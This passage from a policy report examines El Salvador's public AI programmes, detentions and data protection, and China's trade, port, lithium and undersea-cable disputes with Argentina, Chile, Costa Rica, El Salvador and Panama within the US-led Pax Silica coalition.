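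| Programme | Main supplier | Known cost | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoctorSV | Google | About $120 million a year | Running nationally |
| AI tutors in schools | Not clear | No known total | In more than 1,000 schools; all public schools planned by about March 2028 |
| Grok in schools | xAI | No published price | Announced; extent of use unclear |
| Google agreement | Google | At least $500 million over seven years | In force; details secret |
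| Robots and AI in a hospital laboratory | Not clear | Not clear | Announced in November 2026 |
| Nuclear power | None chosen | Not known | Law passed; no reactor |

The laboratory project at Hospital El Salvador should help doctors diagnose infections, according to *Hospital El Salvador incorpora robots e IA para analizar pruebas clínicas* (Alegria, 2026).

*Qué es Pax Silica y cómo beneficia a El Salvador con IA* (Alas, 2026) also connects the country's accession to Pax Silica with Nemotron, Nvidia's family of AI models. The models are open, so El Salvador could keep one as a backup in case Washington restricted a commercial model again, as it did with Anthropic's in June.

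In September, Mayorga, Herbert and other Salvadoran officials attended an event in Washington on the opportunities of superintelligence. Mayorga thanked Google and the US Export-Import Bank for highlighting El Salvador there, according to Diario La Página's *El Salvador lleva su visión tecnológica a Washington* (2026). El Salvador's main value to the coalition may therefore be as an early customer whose experience could persuade other governments to buy.

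### Tax breaks and the capacity to host AI

A 2023 law exempts approved technology companies from income tax, capital gains tax, some municipal taxes and import duties for 15 years. It covers software, AI development and the manufacture of computing equipment. At the standard 30% income tax rate, a company with $10 million in annual taxable profit would save $3 million a year. The exemption is more generous than Costa Rica's usual 6% rate for manufacturers near San José, but a large multinational may have to pay some of the tax it saves to another country under global minimum-tax rules.

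Tax exemptions are most useful to a company that can already make a profit in El Salvador. These approximate figures show some of the other conditions it would find:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| People using the internet | About two-thirds of the population |
| Submarine cables landing in the country | None in 2024 |
| Electricity consumption | About 7 terawatt-hours a year |
| Peak electricity demand | About 1,100 megawatts |
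| Average schooling | Just over seven years |
| Foreign direct investment in all industries | About $640 million in 2024 |

A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power would use 0.88 terawatt-hours a year, an eighth of El Salvador's electricity. A centre as large as the 500-megawatt site planned in Patagonia would use more than 60%. El Salvador gets about a fifth of its electricity from volcanic heat, which is available day and night, but it would need many new power stations to host a large AI centre. Its international data traffic also has to cross neighbouring countries to reach a submarine cable.

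A data centre of around 5 megawatts for government records and local companies would be much more realistic, since it would use less than 1% of the country's electricity. DoctorSV does not need a domestic data centre, because Google can run the AI abroad. The shortage of skilled workers is a longer-term problem. If the school reforms succeed, they could help the technology industry more than a tax exemption would, but today's pupils won't be experienced engineers for at least ten years.

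### Detention, surveillance and personal data

In March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in a weekend, the Legislative Assembly declared a state of exception, which it then renewed monthly. Police could hold suspects for 15 days instead of three before taking them to a judge, and could intercept communications without a warrant. They have arrested more than 90,000 people. Bukele acknowledged in 2024 that the authorities had freed about 8,000 innocent people.

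Amnesty International USA's *The "Shield of the Americas Summit" Is Not Addressing the Challenges* (2026) accuses the authorities of arbitrarily detaining people, including human rights defenders. One of them is Ruth López, an anti-corruption lawyer at Cristosal, whom police arrested in May 2025. Cristosal moved its staff out of the country two months later.

The government replies that it has made Salvadorans safe. In its annual report, *Memoria de Labores Junio 2025* (Vicepresidencia de la República, 2026), the vice-president's office credits Bukele with ending decades of violence. The official murder rate fell from more than 100 per 100,000 people in 2015 to about two in 2024. *FMI avala avances económicos de El Salvador y libera US$138 millones* (Ibarra, 2026) reports that the IMF also associates the economy's better-than-expected performance with improved security and investor confidence.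 These are great benefits, but they do not show that the police had to hold thousands of innocent people to achieve them.

Few institutions can now check President Bukele. His party controls the legislature, which replaced the constitutional judges in 2021 and abolished presidential term limits in 2025. This concentration of power lets the government approve national projects quickly, which helps foreign companies, but a company in a dispute with the government would have less reason to trust the courts.

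The government's growing use of AI makes these concerns more serious. DoctorSV's software listens to private medical conversations, and AI tutors in schools can record years of a child's mistakes and progress. El Salvador has a data protection law, but the president appoints the head of the agency that enforces it. In 2024 hackers published personal information on about five million Salvadorans.

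Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and the digital rights group Access Now reported in 2022 that someone had used Pegasus spyware on the phones of 35 Salvadoran journalists and activists. The government denied any connection with Pegasus. There is no public evidence that police use data from DoctorSV or the schools, but citizens have little independent protection if police try to use it.

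### What makes a partner "trusted"?

The Declaration does not define "trusted partner" or set any civil liberties standard, so El Salvador can support its aims while holding people without due process. Qatar and the UAE, which are also in the coalition, restrict political freedom too. A coalition limited to liberal democracies would lose the Gulf states' energy and capital.

The Trump administration already had its own reasons to call El Salvador reliable. In 2025, Bukele's government imprisoned more than 250 men the United States had deported, most of them Venezuelans, in return for a few million dollars. Their lawyers and families said that many had no criminal record. The arrangement showed Washington that Bukele would cooperate, but not that his government would protect patients' records or companies' legal rights.

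Membership in Pax Silica does not reduce El Salvador's other duties, including those under the human rights treaties it has ratified. Salvadoran rights defenders made this point in February about President Trump's Peace Board, another US-led body the country had joined, according to El Salvador Now's *Membership in Peace Board Does Not Exempt El Salvador From Complying With* (2026).

American agencies and companies could still set stricter conditions for financing or supplying a public AI system. They could ask the government to publish the contract, let independent experts evaluate the service, and require a court order before police see medical or school records. These conditions would protect Salvadorans and make the country safer for the investment its government wants.

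## China's place in the five economies and the pressure to choose

China is Chile's largest customer by far, but it buys much less from the other four countries. Its ties with them include lithium projects and central-bank credit in Argentina and donated public buildings in El Salvador. The United States has put pressure on governments over particular projects, especially ports, cables and telecommunications networks, but the Pax Silica Declaration does not require any of the five to give up their ties with China.

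### Trade, investment and agreements

China is now Latin America's second-largest trading partner, Bencosme (2026) testified to a commission that advises the US Congress. At the same hearing, Margaret Myers (2026) of the Inter-American Dialogue, a Washington think tank, said the era of large Chinese state loans and infrastructure projects in the region had ended (both in *China's Expanding Interests in Latin America*).

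The trade figures in the table are approximate and cover goods exports in 2024.

| Country | Exports to China | Exports to the US | Main Chinese investments and projects | Agreements with Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | $6 billion | $6 billion | Ganfeng and Zijin lithium projects; dams in Santa Cruz | Currency swap; Belt and Road member since 2022 |
| Chile | $38 billion | $16 billion | Tianqi's stake of about 22% in SQM; State Grid's electricity distributors | Free-trade agreement since 2006; Belt and Road member since 2018 |
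| Costa Rica | Under $0.5 billion | $9 billion | Donated national stadium; Chinese-financed highway | Free-trade agreement since 2011; Belt and Road member since 2018 |
| El Salvador | Under $0.2 billion | $2 billion | Donated national library; donated stadium under construction | Belt and Road member since 2018; free-trade talks since 2024 |
| Panama | Under $1 billion | Under $1 billion | Fourth bridge over the canal, built by a Chinese consortium | Left the Belt and Road in 2025; maritime agreement up for renewal |

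The Belt and Road is China's programme of infrastructure and trade links, which countries join by signing a non-binding memorandum. Panama earns most of its foreign income from services, so its goods exports understate its exposure to China. China is the Panama Canal's second-largest user after the United States.

Chile has the most to lose from a break with Beijing. Losing a tenth of its sales to China would cost it about $3.8 billion a year, 15 times the size of the Pax Fund. Costa Rica is far less exposed, since it sells about 20 times as much to the United States as to China and uses its trade agreement with China mostly to import.

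These trade agreements are compatible with membership, because three of the coalition's founders, Australia, South Korea and Singapore, also have free-trade agreements with China.

#### Chinese stakes in lithium

Ganfeng owns just under half of Cauchari-Olaroz, a large lithium operation in Jujuy, and all of the Mariana project in Salta. Zijin owns Tres Quebradas in Catamarca. China is also the main buyer of Argentina's lithium, so replacing the Chinese owners would not by itself change where the lithium goes.

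In Chile, Tianqi bought most of its SQM shares in 2018 for about $4 billion. Its indirect interest in the Salar de Atacama shrank when SQM put its lithium business there into the joint venture with Codelco. SQM holds just under half of the venture, so Tianqi's 22% stake in SQM amounts to about 11% of the venture.

China has influence over the venture both through Tianqi and as a customer. Codelco and SQM needed approval from China's competition authority because they sell so much lithium there. The authority approved the venture in November 2025 on condition that it keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. Chile could not easily redirect that lithium to Pax Silica partners without putting the approval at risk.

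#### Argentina's currency swap

Argentina's central bank has a currency swap with the People's Bank of China, under which each agrees to lend the other its currency. Argentina can draw yuan, with pesos as security, to pay for imports or support its reserves, and it pays interest only on what it draws. The swap line is worth 130 billion yuan, or about $18 billion. Argentina had drawn about $5 billion of it by April 2025, when the two banks extended that part until mid-2026.

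Milei had said before his election that he would not do business with communists, but he kept the swap because repaying $5 billion at once would have drained the country's scarce reserves. Soon after taking office, he did turn down membership of BRICS, a group that includes China, Russia and Brazil. In October 2025, the US Treasury gave Argentina a $20 billion swap line, which made the country less dependent on Chinese credit.

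### Panama's ports

The dispute over Panama's ports began well before the country joined Pax Silica. CK Hutchison, a private Hong Kong conglomerate, had run the terminals at Balboa and Cristóbal since 1997 through a subsidiary, Panama Ports Company. In 2021, Panama extended the 25-year concession for another 25 years.

In January 2025 President Trump claimed that China was operating the Panama Canal. A Panamanian government agency runs it, but critics in Washington saw a security risk in the terminals that the Hong Kong company CK Hutchison ran at both ends. Panama left China's Belt and Road Initiative in February, days after a visit from US Secretary of State Marco Rubio. In March CK Hutchison agreed to sell its interest in the two terminals, along with dozens of ports elsewhere, to a group led by the American investment company BlackRock and the shipping company MSC. Beijing objected, and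 the parties had not completed the sale when the Panamanian courts intervened.

#### The ruling and the new operators

Panama's comptroller general had audited the concession and alleged irregularities. The country's Supreme Court struck down the concession's legal basis on 30 January 2026, according to *Statement of Chairman DiBella on China's Detention of Panama-Flagged Vessels* (DiBella, 2026). Laura DiBella heads the US Federal Maritime Commission, which regulates shipping in American foreign trade.

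Panamanian authorities took over the terminals on 23 February and forcibly removed the company's employees, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2026). The government gave temporary 18-month contracts to APM Terminals at Balboa and Terminal Investment Limited at Cristóbal. DiBella calls them US subsidiaries, but their parent companies are Denmark's Maersk and Swiss-based MSC. The contracts should end in August 2027, so Panama will have to choose longer-term operators during the cargo-verification pilot, if the pilot starts on time.

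CK Hutchison and its subsidiary have each brought an arbitration case against Panama. The subsidiary is claiming more than $2 billion under the concession contract. In August the parent company began its case under an investment treaty, seeking over $1.5 billion for the "destruction" of its investments, according to CNA's *CK Hutchison seeks US$1.5 billion from Panama in treaty dispute arbitration* (2026). The claims may cover some of the same losses, so their total could overstate what Panama might owe.

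CK Hutchison brought the second claim, although the headline of Newsroom Panama's *China Via CK Hutchison is Claiming More than $1.5 Billion from Panama* (2026) attributes it to China. In November Panama was preparing to pay the law firm Hogan Lovells Cadwalader $3.8 million to defend the country, according to La Prensa's *MEF pagará $3.8 millones a firma internacional por arbitraje con CK Hutchison* (2026).

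#### China's response

China's office for Hong Kong affairs called the ruling "shameful and pathetic" and warned of "heavy prices", The Maritime Executive reported. China's transport ministry then summoned Maersk and MSC to Beijing. The state-owned shipping line Cosco stopped calling at Balboa.

The most damaging measure concerned ships that fly Panama's flag. Panama has the world's largest ship registry by number of vessels and earns fees from it, although foreigners own most of the ships. Any country may inspect a foreign ship in its ports and detain it until the crew or owner fixes serious safety defects. Frequent detentions delay ships and cost their owners money, and owners can avoid them by registering their ships elsewhere. China could therefore reduce Panama's income from registry fees without imposing a tariff.

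Detentions of Panamanian ships in mainland Chinese ports reached 140 in May, according to Newsroom Panama's *China Loosens Controls on Panamanian-Flagged Ships* (2026), which uses data from the Tokyo MOU, an Asia-Pacific agreement on ship inspections. The Maritime Executive's *US Committee Urges Sanctions Over China's Detention of Panama-Flagged Ships* describes the same 140 as inspections, up from an average of about 21 a month. "Detentions" is probably right, because Newsroom Panama also reports that 37% of inspections in May ended in one. That implies about 380 inspections:

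140 detentions ÷ 0.37 = about 380 inspections

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which heard Bencosme and Myers, said the inspections caused more than 80 ships to leave the registry in April and another 150 in May. In its annual report in November, the commission called China's conduct "economic coercion" and urged Congress to respond with sanctions. It estimated that the campaign had affected 500 vessels.

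China denies that it was retaliating. On 25 June, the day the Pax Silica summit opened in Washington, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the inspections followed international conventions and did not target any country, according to Global Times' *Chinese actions involving Panama-flagged vessels fully comply with intl conventions* (2026). Guo said that several Panamanian ships had collided with fishing boats in Chinese waters that year, and that many people had died or gone missing.

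The timing suggests that safety was not the only motive for the stricter inspections, although fatal collisions are a good reason for them. Detentions surged after Panama took the ports, then fell to 16 in the first three weeks of July, while the two governments were discussing a new maritime agreement. The share of inspections ending in detention dropped to 10%, and thousands of ships are unlikely to have become so much safer in two months.

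#### The joint statement of 28 April

In early April, Rubio accused China of "bullying" Panama. On 28 April the State Department and several smaller allies in the region issued a joint statement accusing China of violating Panama's sovereignty. The Chinese government called the Trump administration hypocritical, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). That charge was easy to make because Trump had threatened to take back the canal, but American threats did not make it fair for China to penalise shipowners for a Panamanian court's ruling.

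The statement did not quickly end the detentions, which peaked the following month. They fell after direct talks between Panama and China, just as Panama was joining Pax Silica. So Beijing seems to have been reacting to the loss of the ports, and there is no sign that it punished Panama for joining the coalition.

The dispute continued into the autumn. Maritime specialists blamed the detentions for a decline in the registry and called for renewing the agreement with China, according to *Las detenciones en China golpean al registro de naves* (Jiménez, 2026). Panamanian officials attributed the decline to their policy of putting the quality of ships ahead of their number. Both explanations could be true, but the departures in April and May are hard to explain by that policy alone.

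### The Chile–China cable

State-owned China Mobile wants to lay a fibre-optic cable nearly 20,000 kilometres long from Hong Kong to Chile's Valparaíso region. The cable, called the Chile–China Express, would make Beijing less dependent on internet routes through North America, according to eNCA's *The Chinese cable that could trip up Chile's new leader*.

The gain in speed would be modest. Light travels through fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip across the Pacific would take about 0.2 seconds, compared with about 0.23 seconds on a route through California, which is about 23,000 kilometres long each way. Chile would mainly benefit from having a second path if the existing one failed, though the Humboldt cable to Sydney should provide that too.

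The security risk depends largely on who runs the landing station, where the cable comes ashore, because the operator could copy or interrupt traffic. Encryption hides the content of messages, but the operator may still see which networks are communicating and how much data they exchange. Chile could reduce the risk by putting the station under independent control and keeping sensitive government traffic on other cables.

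#### A decree that lasted two days

On 27 January 2026 Chile's transport and telecommunications ministry signed a decree allowing China Mobile to install and operate the cable. The ministry annulled it 48 hours later, citing technical errors, according to MercoPress' *Chile* (2026). President Boric's government said the project was still under evaluation and that the government had not formally approved anything, because the comptroller general had not cleared the decree.

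On 20 February the State Department imposed visa bans on the minister, Juan Carlos Muñoz, his telecommunications undersecretary, Claudio Araya, and an aide, Guillermo Petersen. Mufarech and Gonzalez report in *US Revokes Visas For Chile Officials Over China Cable Plan* that the measure also made their immediate families generally ineligible to enter the United States. Washington accused the three of compromising telecommunications infrastructure and undermining regional security.

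Chile's foreign minister, Alberto van Klaveren, called the accusation "absolutely false" and sent a protest note. China's embassy in Santiago accused Washington of "hegemonic" conduct. The US ambassador, Brandon Judd, said the United States had first exhausted its diplomatic options and that Chilean officials had not been open about the project, according to Newsday (2026). He also spoke of foreign intrusions into Chilean telecommunications systems, but gave no verifiable details.

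Boric described the bans as a surprise. According to T13's *Cable chino* (2026), Araya and Petersen later told the New York Times that the government had known since January that Washington might impose the bans. Their account supports Judd's claim that he gave a warning, but not his claim about the danger. Responsible Statecraft's *Chile, meet Donroe* objects that the United States punished Chile for merely considering a cable to Asia, though the United States has 30 such cables itself. The comparison is fair regarding Chile's right to trade data with Asia, but it does not address the concern about a Chinese state company operating the cable.

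#### Still under review

Kast inherited the decision in March and had still not made it when he went to China eight months later. By August the United States had restored Muñoz's visa, according to CNN Chile's *Estados Unidos levanta sanción contra exministro Juan Carlos Muñoz* (2026). Judd had said the cable project was over, but in September Chile's telecommunications minister said it was still under review (Vargas, 2026, *Chinese Undersea Cable to Chile Still Under Review Despite US Objections*). The telecommunications regulator, the foreign ministry and the undersecretariat for the armed forces were examining it. The regulator had raised more than seven points about cybersecurity and data protection, T13 reported.

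China Mobile reaffirmed its plans in November and might extend the cable to other places in the region, according to Vicuña's *China Mobile reafirma planes de inversión en Chile* (2026). But the cable was not among Kast's priorities for the trip, according to BioBioChile's *El cable submarino chino queda fuera de las prioridades de la gira* (2026). President Xi received Kast cordially and asked for freedom of investment. Xi left explicit criticism to a foreign ministry spokeswoman, who had already voiced it, according to T13's *El estilo de Xi Jinping y los sutiles mensajes* (2026).

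Gilberto Aranda of the University of Chile expects Kast to leave the project on hold and try to balance the two powers, according to El Mostrador's *Gilberto Aranda* (2026). A long technical review lets Kast avoid both a refusal that would offend China and an approval that would anger Washington. But China Mobile cannot build the cable while the project is under review, so delay gives the United States most of what it wants.

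#### Visas as a means of pressure

In April the State Department widened its visa policy for the whole hemisphere. It can now restrict visas for people who knowingly help adversaries "acquire or control key assets and strategic resources", according to Al Jazeera's *US State Department restricts visas for those who 'support adversaries'*. This wording could conceivably cover an official who approved a Chinese purchase of a lithium project.

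Several Costa Rican legislators who had questioned the exclusion of Huawei from 5G networks lost their US visas in 2025. So did former president Óscar Arias, who had established relations with Beijing. Such revocations are easy for Washington to impose and affect politicians personally, but they can also make a government's later decision look like obedience.

### The State Department's draft letter

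In August 2026 Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would turn the pressure into a general rule. The letter warned that countries could not belong to Pax Silica and also join a competing Chinese-led body (Reuters, carried by AsiaOne as *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026). It was addressed to the 35 signatories of the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, so it would probably go to all five Latin American governments.

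Without naming China, the drafters objected to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own" and told governments, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." They also described signing the Declaration as a commitment, not just a membership subscription. These statements went beyond the text the five had signed. The Declaration has no procedure for expelling a signatory, so Washington would probably have to enforce this stance against conflicting initiatives by withholding invitations and projects.

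#### The Chinese-led body

The body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Xi launched in July 2026 with headquarters in Shanghai. Under the draft founding agreement, as described in Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*, members are to cooperate on AI governance, technical standards and safe development, for civilian purposes only. They also aim to narrow the technological gap between countries.

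WAICO overlaps only partly with Pax Silica because it is an intergovernmental organisation concerned mainly with AI rules, standards and access rather than supply chains. A country could in principle discuss safety standards in Shanghai while selling copper to American allies. The two would conflict more directly if WAICO promoted technical standards that favoured Chinese equipment or required members to share information about American systems.

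China promotes its open models as an alternative to dependence on American companies. A government does not have to join WAICO to use them, so the five countries would give up little by staying out. But Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models. Such limits could make China an unreliable supplier too, although it could not switch off a model that a government had already downloaded.

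#### Kazakhstan as the test case

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese-led WAICO. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the Pax Silica Declaration and the Joint Statement in Washington in June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure*. Kazakhstan then became a founding member of WAICO. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev called WAICO's creation "a decision of historic significance", according to Akorda, the Kazakh presidency's website.

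Kazakhstan has reasons to want both initiatives. It borders and trades heavily with China and Russia, and it has minerals that the United States wants. IntelliNews reported that neither Kazakhstan nor Uzbekistan, which has joined only the Chinese initiative, seemed inclined to accept the American demand.

The letter is not known to have become policy. Reuters could not learn when the department would send it or whether officials might change it first. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Have to Choose Between US and Chinese AI Initiatives* dates the draft to June, but Reuters described it as undated, and June was when governments signed the joint statement. Membership reached 26 when Paraguay joined in October only if Kazakhstan is still counted, so Washington had apparently not expelled Kazakhstan two months after the leak.

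The draft would have limited what the five Latin American countries could join later, but it would not have forced any of them to leave WAICO, because none was known to be a member in August. The threat of losing their place in the coalition is also weaker than it looks, because the five had received no known money from the Pax Fund by December. A government would worry more about the tariffs or visa bans that might follow a quarrel with Washington.

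### How Beijing and Washington make their cases

Chinese state media have criticised the coalition more directly than the country's diplomats have in the disputes with Panama and Chile. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese analysts who call the draft letter a zero-sum move that could split AI supply chains. They expect the move to fail and contrast it with what they describe as China's open approach. Their views are consistent with Xi's presentation of WAICO as an alternative to American influence, though they are not a formal foreign ministry statement.

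The State Department would not comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". An unnamed US official explained the reasoning behind the draft to Reuters, saying "you can't have it both ways." The official argued that a country could not credibly be a trusted partner in one technology system while joining an initiative China had designed to promote a competing vision.

China's claim to openness is hard to accept because its government restricts exports of critical minerals and held up Panamanian ships after a Panamanian court ruled against a Hong Kong company. The American official's argument makes sense for secret chip designs or security systems, but a meeting about AI standards gives participants little that could harm the United States. Several of the closest US allies also discuss AI governance with China at the United Nations.

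### Can the five work with both powers?

The behaviour of the five since June supports the view that they can join Pax Silica and keep their economic ties with China. Kast met Xi less than five months after Chile signed. Argentina's foreign minister has said that its agreements with Washington do not exclude Chinese investors, and Zijin's lithium project there has RIGI benefits. Panama was negotiating with Beijing over shipping when it joined the coalition. Japan, South Korea and Australia have been members from the start, and China is the largest trading partner of all three.

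Those who expect membership to bring exclusions can cite earlier decisions. Panama left the Belt and Road, Costa Rica kept Huawei out of 5G, and Chile withdrew its approval of the cable. Argentina's trade treaty with the United States would bar it from buying nuclear fuel from certain countries. The Panama pilot is meant as an alternative to a rival's logistics platform. Pax Silica caused none of these exclusions, but it gives the United States another opportunity to ask for more.

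The two arguments mostly concern different parts of the economy. Washington has not asked Chile to stop selling copper to China, and could not offer another buyer for all of it. It objects much more strongly to Chinese companies controlling infrastructure that carries other people's goods or data, such as ports, cables and mobile networks. The five countries can probably continue ordinary trade with both powers, but they should expect to have to choose between them in these sectors.

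Lithium is the hardest case because it is both an ordinary export and a strategic resource. The United States might accept Chinese customers but oppose new Chinese owners, especially now that Argentina has said it intends to prefer American partners. Argentina and Chile would be in a better position if they set public rules for foreign ownership that applied to every country. Investors could then see why a government had refused a purchase, and officials could base their decisions on the rules, not only on the latest request from Washington or Beijing.

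The countries also differ in how much they would lose by choosing a side. Costa Rica and El Salvador sell so little to China that they would lose fairly little by siding with Washington, though El Salvador might lose future Chinese donations. Panama needs good relations with both the United States and China, the canal's two largest users. Nothing Pax Silica has offered so far could replace Chile's sales to China, so Chile has the strongest reason to resist a general rule and to settle disputes one project at a time.
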